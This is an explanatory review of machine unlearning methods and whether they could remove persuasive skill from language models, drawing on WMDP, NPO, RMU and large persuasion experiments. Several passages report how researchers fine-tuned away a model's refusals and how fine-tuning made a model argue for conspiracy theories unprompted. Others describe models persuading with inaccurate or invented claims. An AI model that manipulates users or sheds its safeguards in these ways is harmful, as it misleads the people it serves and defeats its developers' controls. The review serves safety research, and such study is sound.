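# Machine unlearning of persuasive skill in language models

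## What is machine unlearning, and why consider it for persuasion?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it loses something it learned but keeps the rest. Researchers first worked on it as a way to delete people's personal data from models. More recently, they have used it to try to remove dangerous knowledge, mostly in biology, from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models can also write persuasive messages, which can shift what readers think about a political question or whether they give to charity. This skill can help both honest campaigns and frauds, and a developer might want some models to lack it. Whether unlearning could remove it is an open question, because no one appears to have published an experiment that tries.

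### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and gives every possible next word a probability. The numbers that determine those probabilities are called weights, and even a small model has several billion. The weights start out random. A training program then feeds the model text and adjusts the weights slightly to make each word that actually came next more likely. After trillions of words, the model has learned spelling, chemistry and how people persuade each other. All of this is stored in the same weights, so there is no separate entry for chemistry that an engineer could delete.

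Fine-tuning continues this kind of training on the finished model, using a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

Most unlearning is fine-tuning with an unusual aim, and it needs two collections of examples. The forget set shows what the model is to lose; the retain set shows what it is to keep. In the simplest method, gradient ascent, the program runs training backwards on the forget set, so that each adjustment makes that text less probable. Since the same weights also serve every other kind of text, this alone can wreck the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, give the usual remedy, which is to minimise two quantities together:

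$$L_u = L_f + \lambda L_r$$

$L_f$ falls as the forget-set text becomes less probable, $L_r$ falls as the model does better on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_r$ relative to $L_f$. The designer specifies what to forget and what to keep only through the examples. If the forget set represents the target poorly, the method will remove the wrong thing. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) treats this dependence on the forget set as common to all unlearning methods.

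### From deleting records to removing abilities

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, with data deletion in mind. The main motive for later work was European data protection law, which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data (Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation). If the company has already trained a model on the data, deleting the original file leaves its influence in the weights. Training a new model from scratch without the file is sure to remove that influence, but it costs far too much to repeat for every request. One early shortcut, SISA, splits the training data into parts and trains a separate small model on each, so the company has to retrain only the small models that were trained on the file. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical for modern language models, partly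 because developers would have to plan for them before training.

Researchers therefore settled for approximation. Given training data $D$ and a forget set $F$, they look for a procedure that needs little compute and produces a model resembling one trained on $D$ without $F$. This standard is demanding but clear, because the comparison model is well defined even when it is impractical to train.

Requests to remove dangerous capabilities are different. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and found that the targets of unlearning now include abstract things such as biases and capabilities. Developers usually handle these by collecting texts related to the target and making the model unlearn the texts. But a developer worried about bioweapons cares more about what the model can do with virology than about whether it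 forgets particular virology papers.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call the two goals "untraining" and "unlearning". Untraining removes the influence of the listed examples, while unlearning, in their stricter sense, removes the whole behaviour that the examples represent. Their example is a model that recognises shapes, with a forget set of two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still recognises circles, because the remaining data contains plenty of them, and fails only on the star, which was rare. After perfect unlearning, it fails on all circles and all stars. Unlearning therefore treats the forget set as a sample of an ability and has to generalise from it, much as ordinary learning does.

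The difference between untraining and unlearning is large for persuasion. Suppose a company assembles ten thousand persuasive essays as its forget set. Untraining them would change almost nothing, since the model was trained on millions of others. Unlearning would mean approximating a model that was never trained on persuasive writing, and it is hard to say what such a model would be like. Its training data would have to exclude advertisements and editorials, and perhaps also product reviews, cover letters, sermons and much of every internet forum. Triantafillou and colleagues restrict their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the data makes sense, and they leave general capabilities out of scope. Their example of a general capability is edge detection, the ability to pick out outlines in an image, which a model can acquire from almost any pictures. Persuasion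 looks closer to edge detection than to virology, though no one has tested this by training a model on text stripped of persuasion.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for deleting specified training data. In their view, WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, measures how well a method suppresses a capability and has little to do with unlearning. Many researchers still use the term more broadly, and an attempt to remove persuasive skill would count as unlearning only in that broader sense.

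### Facts, skills and tendencies

An example of a fact is that the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at the sequence GAATTC. A skill would be writing a letter that gets a landlord to return a deposit. A tendency would be telling a user that a weak business plan is brilliant when the user only asked for a spelling check.

Facts, skills and tendencies call for different tests. An examiner can write down most of the questions that would reveal whether a model knows a fact, such as where the enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA. This isn't possible for a skill, because a skill carries over to cases the model has never met. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission and must now undo it. Making the model fail on those problems shows little if it can still solve new ones. A test for a tendency should measure how often the model does something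 unasked, not how well it does it.

Persuasion is both a skill and a tendency. A model might write a superb campaign speech on request but otherwise give balanced answers, while another might push its opinions on everyone and convince nobody. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) distinguish trying to persuade from succeeding. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, on arguments about uncontroversial topics from a collection made by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They left out the deliberately deceptive arguments. Then they presented the model with simulated users who doubted various claims, without instructing it to persuade them. On conspiracy theories, the share of first replies that argued for the claim rose from 23 to 59 percent. The team measured the model's tendency to persuade, but not whether its replies would have changed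 anyone's mind.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also fine-tuned a small model on Anthropic's arguments, and they tested its effect on readers' attitudes in an experiment with 835 people. The extra training increased that effect by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest gain. Examples from the same source therefore raised the tendency to persuade in one model and the skill in another. Unlearning a forget set of persuasive essays might well lower both, but that is a guess from two experiments that trained models on persuasive text rather than making them unlearn it. Experimenters should therefore measure both, as Google DeepMind (2026) already does in its studies of manipulation, where it calls skill "efficacy" and tendency "propensity".

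### Refusal and removal

A company that wants its chatbot to stop writing propaganda can fine-tune it to decline instead of using unlearning, but the ability to write propaganda then stays in the model's weights. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress it. They class training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression, and even Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), one of the best-known methods for hazardous knowledge.

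Further training is the practical test of whether a method has removed an ability or only suppressed it. If a little fine-tuning brings the ability back, and the same fine-tuning would not give it to a model that had never learned it, the method only suppressed it. If the ability has been removed, restoring it takes at least as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the difference may not matter much. Users can try to get around the model's refusals with prompts, but they cannot alter the weights, and the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, users can alter them, and the developer can no longer monitor use or cut off access. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, warns that releasing weights may let others remove any safeguard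 trained into the model. Techniques that steer the model while it runs, without changing its weights, offer no better protection because they leave the underlying knowledge intact, as *CRISP* (2025) points out.

Dalmiere and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1, a model whose weights Meta had released. It still declined some requests to be more persuasive, so the team trained the refusals away before continuing the study. Retraining a small model also takes little equipment. Chang and colleagues did all their experiments on a single graphics processor, and the longest run took four hours. Refusal is therefore a weak barrier to persuasion against people who have a model's weights. Removing the skill would be a stronger barrier, but both experiments also show that anyone with a few thousand good arguments can train a model to be more persuasive. Even perfect removal would therefore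 make a persuasive model harder to build, but still possible.

### Should a developer want this?

Fraud is the most obvious reason to remove persuasive skill from a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "pig butchering" gangs, who befriend victims online before taking their money, and who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging. ChatGPT also made it less obvious that the writers were non-native speakers, but that help came from its fluency in English. A model that had lost its persuasive skill but kept its fluency would still be useful to the gangs.

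A model might also influence people without any criminal involved. The developer of a shopping assistant might fine-tune it on harmless sales talk and end up, as Chang and colleagues did, with a model that argues for conspiracy theories. The problem here is the model's tendency to make such arguments, so the natural fix is to change that tendency. Removing the skill would be a backstop, because the model could still make the arguments but would be less persuasive.

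The case against removing persuasive skill is that so many people have good reasons to persuade. Dalmiere and colleagues cite four experiments, with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were more influential than generic ones, on subjects including exercise and charitable giving. They also cite a study of consumer complaints in which ChatGPT's versions got a favourable outcome 42.9 percent of the time, against 36.4 percent for the originals. A health department planning a vaccination campaign wants this skill, and so does a tenant with a bad landlord or a teacher who needs a model essay for a debating class. A company can vet the few people who need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, but it cannot vet everyone who has to write a cover letter. This seems a strong reason not to remove persuasion from a general-purpose assistant, but a weaker one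 for a model with a narrow purpose, such as tutoring children or providing medical information, where the user never asked for an advocate.

The developers' own safety policies leave the matter unsettled. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories in its first framework but dropped it in April 2025. Its stated reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was that persuasion did not meet the company's definition of severe harm. OpenAI now lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but describes its approach as exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing before it. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and still marks it as exploratory in the April 2026 version of its framework.

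When OpenAI dropped the category, an outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is more amorphous than a risk such as chemical weapons and hard to evaluate before release. This reason for hesitation also applies to unlearning, because a developer who cannot measure a model's persuasive ability before release cannot measure whether unlearning has removed it.

### What can stand in for a direct experiment

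The closest published work on persuasion does not remove persuasive skill from models. Chang and colleagues and Dalmiere and colleagues each added persuasion to a model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a section on the "mitigation of persuasion risks", but the training it describes teaches models to resist persuasion and might leave them just as persuasive as before.

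The remaining evidence comes from related problems, some closer to persuasion than others. Work on unlearning hazardous facts shows how the methods change a model internally and how durable the changes are, but persuasion lacks the clear boundary that a fact has. Attempts to remove other skills, the subject of *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025), are a better guide, because a skill has to disappear even in cases that the forget set didn't include. Coding may be easier to remove than persuasion, because methods can use the visible differences between code and other text, whereas a persuasive paragraph can look much like an informative one. Experiments on toxicity and deception are more relevant to a model's tendency to persuade than to its skill at persuading.

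Unlearning persuasion could damage a model's other writing, and the likely damage depends on how the model persuades. If it relies mainly on a few rhetorical habits, an unlearning method might find and remove them. But if it persuades by writing clearly and bringing up relevant facts, any method that makes it less persuasive may also make its honest explanations worse.

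## How do the methods for erasing facts work?

Researchers designed the best-known unlearning methods to remove facts and have often tested them on the same benchmark of hazardous knowledge, WMDP. The methods need only a forget set and a retain set, so researchers could also run them on persuasive essays. Whether they would remove persuasive skill is much less certain, because their success so far depends partly on features of facts that persuasion lacks.

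### The WMDP test

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public test of whether a model knows things that would help someone build a weapon. Academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 multiple-choice questions, at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408), and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing questions about real weapons would have been dangerous, so the writers asked about closely related knowledge. One sample question is about a mutation that often appears when poliovirus adapts to growing in cell culture.

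The team also removed 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and used them to check the public ones. Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights, scored about the same on the unpublished questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. The public questions therefore seem to work as a proxy for the sensitive ones, at least for biology.

Each question has four options, labelled A, B, C and D. The scoring program counts the letter to which the model gives the highest probability as the model's answer. Random answers would be right about 25 percent of the time, so researchers count accuracy near 25 percent as forgetting. A score far below that would be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can still identify it.

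A model that could no longer understand English would also score 25 percent, so Li and colleagues used two more tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, and in MT-Bench, GPT-4 judges the quality of the model's conversation.

The forget set for biology consisted of research papers that the team had used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "data exfiltration". A language model then rated how much each passage would help an attacker, and the team kept those that scored at least 9 out of 10. The questions were not in the forget set, so a method had to generalise from the texts to the questions.

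Li and colleagues also collected harmless texts on biology and computing as retain sets, but RMU, the method they introduced, worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The harmless biology texts were similar enough to the forget set to reteach the model some of the hazardous biology. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

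### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent runs training backwards on the forget set, which means that the program lowers this loss:

$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_{D_f}$ is the average over the forget set. The logarithm is −0.7 when the model gives a forget-set answer a probability of 0.5, −4.6 at 0.01, and −13.8 at one in a million. The loss has no lower limit, so the program keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

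In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) ran into this problem when they tried to stop a small model from giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches of examples, the harmful replies in the forget set had become extremely improbable, but the model still produced others like them. After about 1,000 batches, it produced only blank space. By then, gradient ascent had also damaged its replies to harmless questions. One model repeated the word "Answer" when asked which language all people in Europe speak.

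Gradient difference adds a second term that keeps the retain set probable, giving the sum $L_f + \lambda L_r$ from the previous section, with $L_{GA}$ as the forget term. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the retain term slows the damage but does not reliably prevent it. They used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model can only have learned about these authors from TOFU, so researchers can easily train a comparison model that never saw the ones to be forgotten.

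When a model was trained to forget 1 percent of the authors, gradient ascent brought it closest to the comparison model at the sixth training step, with or without a retain term. After that, the model's performance fell sharply. A developer could stop training early, but the best step to stop at varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues traced the collapse to how much gradient ascent changes the weights. In a simple classifier, an example changes the weights as much after the model has forgotten it as before, so the weights keep moving away from their original values at a constant rate. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes these changes smaller as the model forgets.

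NPO adapts a common way of training chatbots, in which developers give the model pairs of answers to the same prompt and train it to prefer the better one. NPO leaves out the better answers and treats everything in the forget set as a worse one. Its loss is:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

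The new symbols are $p_{ref}$, the probability that the original model gave to the same text, and $\beta$, a positive number that the designer chooses. As $p_\theta$ approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. In each training step, NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent would for a given example, but multiplies the change by

$$W = \frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta} + p_{ref}^{\beta}}$$

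Suppose $\beta$ is 1. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so $W$ is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. Once the model gives an answer a tenth of its original probability, $W$ falls to 0.18. At a hundredth, $W$ is 0.02 and the example has almost no further effect. A smaller $\beta$ makes $W$ fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ nears zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, the weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof does not cover language models, but their experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat gave similar results. When that model was trained to forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain term made its answers statistically hard to tell from the comparison model's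 while largely preserving its other abilities. With further tuning, the same method worked even for 90 percent of the authors.

### Representation Misdirection for Unlearning

Gradient ascent and NPO target a model's output probabilities, while RMU targets its activations. A language model processes text in dozens of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, the activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Each layer builds on the activations from the layer before. RMU distorts the activations for hazardous text at an early layer, so that later layers can no longer use them.

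The program begins by picking a random direction $u$, which is a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and it keeps this direction throughout. The forget term measures how far the activations for forget-set text are from a target in that direction:

$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \lVert a_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $a_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ in the model being changed, $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $c$ sets how long the target is. The retain term measures how far the activations for retain-set text have moved from those of the original model:

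$$L_{retain} = \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \lVert a_\theta(t) - a_{orig}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

The program lowers $L_{forget} + \alpha L_{retain}$, where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the retain set.

Suppose each activation contains two numbers, rather than the thousands in a real model. Let the direction be (0.6, 0.8) and the scale $c$ be 10, so the target is (6, 8). A token in a virology paper has the activation (2, 1), so its forget loss is $(2-6)^2 + (1-8)^2 = 65$. A token in a Wikipedia article has the activation (1, 2). Its retain loss is 0 because training has not yet changed the model.

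Suppose a change to the weights moves the virology token to (3, 3). Its forget loss falls to $(3-6)^2 + (3-8)^2 = 34$. The same change moves the Wikipedia token slightly, to (1.3, 2), so its retain loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. If $\alpha$ is 100, the total loss is $34 + 9 = 43$, which is lower than 65. But if the Wikipedia token had moved to (1.6, 2), the total would have been $34 + 36 = 70$, which is higher than 65. RMU therefore favours changes that affect hazardous text much more than ordinary text.

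Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ between 350 and 1,600 and ran at most 500 batches. They changed only three neighbouring layers, so the method takes little compute. An earlier version of RMU pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject. The team then found that this worked because it made the activations longer and that the direction did not matter, so they switched to a random direction.

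After RMU, a model therefore doesn't write about viruses as a novice would, and it may not write sensibly about them at all. The team ran an automated search for prompts that would get Yi-34B, a larger model, to answer two hazardous questions. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, but after RMU the model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps. Gibberish is acceptable if the subject is how to make influenza deadlier, but the developer of a tutoring assistant would want it to write plain, neutral prose instead of persuasive prose, and RMU's loss doesn't train it to do that.

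### How well RMU works

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three models with public weights. The table gives the scores before and after unlearning, as percentages except for MT-Bench. GPT-4 scored 9.13 on MT-Bench.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
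| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell most of the way to the level of guessing, with little loss of general knowledge or conversational ability. Yao and colleagues' method, which builds on gradient ascent, did far worse on Zephyr-7B, leaving accuracy on the biology questions at 59.5 percent and cutting the MT-Bench score to 1.00.

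RMU lowers average accuracy on MMLU only slightly, but it causes large losses in subjects close to the erased material. Zephyr-7B's accuracy in virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, which is no better than guessing, although in college biology it fell only from 68.1 to 63.2. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. But fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance.

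Results on newer models are mixed. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on four models and found that a method's side effects varied from one model to another. On Llama-3.1-8B, RMU had a large but imprecise effect. It raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about 100-fold on related texts that the model was supposed to keep. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles stayed the same.

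Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, combined forgetting and retained general knowledge into a single score. RMU clearly improved this score only for Mistral-7B and barely changed it for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Olmo3-7B. The Llama result is odd, since RMU had a large effect on the same model in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests. The settings may explain the difference, because Atil and colleagues found that the best value of $\alpha$ varied greatly between models. Their own version of RMU, which adjusts $\alpha$ automatically, did best on Mistral, Qwen and Olmo but scored zero on Llama.

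Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and hazardous knowledge can remain there after unlearning. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) describes tests on two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The versions of RMU in the comparison failed to remove the knowledge from the working, and only a new method designed for the purpose succeeded. A test that checks only the letter given as the final answer would miss this failure.

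Other methods may do better on newer models. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, report that their method removed almost all of the targeted knowledge, as measured by WMDP, while reducing general ability by 1.7 percent. It also worked on Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3. But many researchers still use old models. For example, in November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presented a method that beat RMU on WMDP, but the comparison used two small models from 2023, Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B. None of these studies tested unlearning on a leading commercial model.

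### Questions with one right answer

The program can compute all of these losses from texts alone, without questions that have right answers. Right answers matter when a developer chooses the settings. Li and colleagues tried RMU at every layer from the third to the last, and varied $\alpha$ and the length of training. They could compare the results easily because a computer can mark thousands of multiple-choice questions without human help.

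The direct way to score a persuasive essay, which has no answer key, is to measure whether it changes readers' minds. Dalmiere and colleagues needed 835 people to do this in their experiment. Repeating such an experiment for every combination of layer and $\alpha$ would be impractical. A developer would probably have to replace the readers with another language model, and would then need to know how well its judgments match theirs.

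Persuasion also has no obvious equivalent of the 25 percent that marks a fact as forgotten. Writing that changes nobody's opinion may be the wrong target, because even a plain, accurate summary of a vaccine trial can change opinions, and a developer would presumably want the model to keep writing such summaries. A model that writes gibberish would also persuade nobody, so a low persuasion score would mean little without tests of the model's other writing.

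If a question has a right answer, it is also clear what the model should do after unlearning. When Zhang and colleagues asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with NPO and a retain term replied in fluent sentences of the usual form but got the details wrong. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the specific facts. This result is close to ideal for an invented author's birthplace. For persuasion, it could be the opposite of what a developer wants, because a charity appeal that kept all its rhetoric but got its figures wrong would be false and might persuade just as well.

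### Recognisable vocabulary

Hazardous texts are easy to find because they contain unusual words. Li and colleagues collected their cybersecurity forget set with about twenty search phrases, and a page that mentions "voltage glitching" is very likely to be about attacking hardware. Persuasive texts don't have such a distinctive vocabulary. A search for "you should" or "we must" would find plenty of advice and instructions but miss an essay that persuades through a story.

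Vocabulary probably also helps during training. RMU has to distort the activations for the forget set while leaving those for Wikitext alone, and it can use any difference between the two that lowers the loss. Topic is an obvious difference between virology papers and Wikipedia articles. The side effects fit this explanation, since performance fell far more on virology than on college biology. Li and colleagues also released forget sets for economics, law and physics so that others could practise unlearning, choosing those subjects partly because they were relatively separate from the rest of MMLU.

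A persuasive text mostly uses the vocabulary of its topic. An article arguing for lower bus fares and a council report on bus fares will both mention passengers, routes and subsidies. If the forget set contained a hundred essays about buses and the retain set was Wikitext, RMU could succeed by distorting how the model processes any text about buses. The model would then write badly about buses but could still argue well for free school meals. A forget set with essays on thousands of topics would remove this shortcut, but others would remain. Essays often address the reader directly and encyclopedia articles rarely do, so RMU might distort how the model processes any text containing the word "you".

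The natural remedy is to pair each persuasive essay with a neutral text on the same topic, so that they differ mainly in persuasiveness. This would make the retain set resemble the forget set, and RMU performed worse under that condition in biology. The problem may be smaller for persuasion, because the similar biology texts retaught the model hazardous facts, whereas facts about bus fares are harmless and worth keeping. But neutral texts can also contain good arguments, which might restore some of the skill. No one appears to have tried such pairs with persuasion.

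### Recall at certain tokens and layers

Researchers can often find where a model recalls a fact, mainly through a technique called causal tracing. Suppose a model correctly completes the sentence "The enzyme EcoRI cuts DNA at the sequence". The researcher first records all the activations and the probability of the correct next token, then adds noise to the input so that the model gets the answer wrong. Finally, the researcher runs the noisy input many times, restoring a single original activation each time, to see which ones bring back the right answer.

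Such studies, which Atil and colleagues summarise, have found that information about the subject of a sentence, here the enzyme, is strongest at the subject's own tokens in the early layers. The last token before the answer becomes important in the middle and later layers. Fang and colleagues describe the feed-forward blocks, which are part of each layer, as the place where facts are stored. The first half of a block recognises the input, and the second half supplies the associated information. The rest of the layer, called attention, combines information from different parts of the text.

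RMU and the method of Fang and colleagues both use this division by changing only feed-forward blocks. They leave attention alone because the model needs it for language in general, and changing it could damage everything the model writes. Li and colleagues found the right layers for RMU by trial and error, while Fang and colleagues choose theirs with causal tracing.

This form of causal tracing requires a correct next token, so researchers can't apply it to persuasion. A fundraising letter that begins "Last winter, the shelter" could continue in many equally persuasive ways. Its effect may also depend on choices that span whole paragraphs, such as which fact comes first and whether to answer an objection. A model's activations might still reflect such choices, but researchers would need another way to detect them.

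The choice of layer may also matter more for persuasion than for facts. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects activations while the model runs. The choice of layer mattered more on WMDP than on TOFU, which the team attribute to WMDP testing higher-level reasoning and not just the recall of memorised facts. If persuasion relies even more on such reasoning, a developer would have to search the layers carefully and test persuasion for each candidate. Persuasion may also be spread across many layers, with no small group to target. Atil and colleagues found this to be true of toxic language, on which an approach like RMU had little effect.

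## What does a model's persuasive ability consist of?

Whether unlearning could remove a model's persuasive skill without making its other writing worse depends on how models persuade. The best evidence comes from experiments where researchers varied how models argued and measured how much people's opinions changed. None of these experiments removed an ability from a model, so any conclusion about unlearning is an inference from them.

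### The largest experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments run in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, some of whom took part more than once). They covered 19 language models and 707 political positions, such as that British police should be free to use live facial recognition in public.

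Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they supported a position, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. They then chatted with a model for two to ten turns and gave the same ratings again. The model had instructions to persuade them without revealing this goal. People in the control group mostly chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or office work.

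The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in percentage points. If the persuaded group averages 68 and the control group 60, the effect is 8 points. The effect was 8.6 points for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8 points for the March 2025 version. In the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

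The researchers told every model to persuade, so they measured skill, not tendency.

### Facts did better than rhetoric

In each persuasive conversation, the team gave the model one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could, and the others described approaches from research on persuasion. The table compares each prompt's effect with that of the basic prompt, averaged over all three experiments. It also gives the number of fact-checkable claims that models made per conversation in the third experiment.

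| Prompt | Approach | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Choose among all the other approaches | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | No particular approach | 0 | 4.3 |
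| Storytelling | Tell stories about individuals | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the listener's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models moved opinions by 10.60 points with the information prompt and by 8.34 with the basic prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which campaigners have used successfully in person, did worse than no advice. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these approaches may work less well for a machine than for a human, for example because people think a machine has less empathy.

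GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization, the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75 percent among the models that commercial developers had trained. These percentages describe differences between combinations, so they don't show how much of the opinion change the claims caused.

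Models therefore seem to persuade partly by recalling and using facts. This is a problem for a developer who plans to remove rhetorical technique. A forget set of moral appeals and moving stories would target approaches that, on average, added nothing to a plain instruction to persuade. A model that had lost them could still fill its replies with evidence, which was the most effective approach in the experiments.

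The inference has a weakness, though. With the basic prompt, models could use any technique they had learned, and they may have used several. Telling a model to use moral appeals didn't help in the experiments, but a model that couldn't make them at all might still be less persuasive.

Some techniques that stand out in models' writing may not be what persuades people. In *I understand your perspective*, Dönmez and Falenska (2025) had three older models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions and mark the comments that succeed. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often by opening with a phrase like the paper's title. Human comments that had changed the poster's mind seldom did this, but they were more likely than other human comments to offer knowledge or point to something the commenter and poster had in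 common.

Crowdworkers judged the models' replies more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 percent of comparisons, but nobody measured whether any poster's opinion changed. An unlearning method could probably find and remove a stock opening, but this might change the style of a model's arguments much more than their effect.

### Most of the effect needs few facts

Facts account for only part of a model's persuasive effect. With the basic prompt, models made about four checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment and fewer in the others. At 0.30 points each, four claims would account for 1.2 of the 8.34 points. With deep canvassing, models made between about 1 and 2.5 claims and still moved opinions by roughly 6.8 points. A model that lost every checkable fact might therefore keep most of its persuasive effect, although no one has tested such a model.

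The rest may come from ordinary argument, which the count of claims can miss because its instructions excluded anything obvious or widely known. For example, a model might argue that building houses on a disused car park would spare farmland elsewhere. This is a reason to support the policy, but it might not be counted. If much of the effect comes from giving sensible reasons in clear prose, neither a list of facts nor a list of rhetorical techniques would account for it.

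Claims don't have to be true to persuade. Grok-3, a model from the company xAI, made 35 claims per conversation with the information prompt, and fact-checking software rated only 45 percent of them accurate. Its persuasive effect was still 11.8 points, compared with 9.0 under the other prompts. In another test, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up facts whenever this would be more persuasive, and its effect did not change significantly. This test is weak because the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 points, but the Grok result is stronger evidence.

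A model that unlearning had left fluent but inaccurate, as happened with the invented authors after negative preference optimization, might therefore keep its influence.

All these results also come from British politics, where a listener may never have heard the relevant statistics. Facts might matter much less in fraud, because a fraudster who spends weeks befriending a victim relies more on trust than on statistics. A developer worried about fraud should not assume that the eight prompts would rank the same way.

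### Choosing the facts may be the skill

The information prompt combined a request for facts with guidance on rhetorical technique. It included instructions to lead with the most compelling evidence, focus on things the listener probably didn't know, and address common misconceptions, along with a recommendation to use analogies. Because the experiments compared whole prompts, they can't separate the effect of knowing many facts from the effect of choosing and ordering them well.

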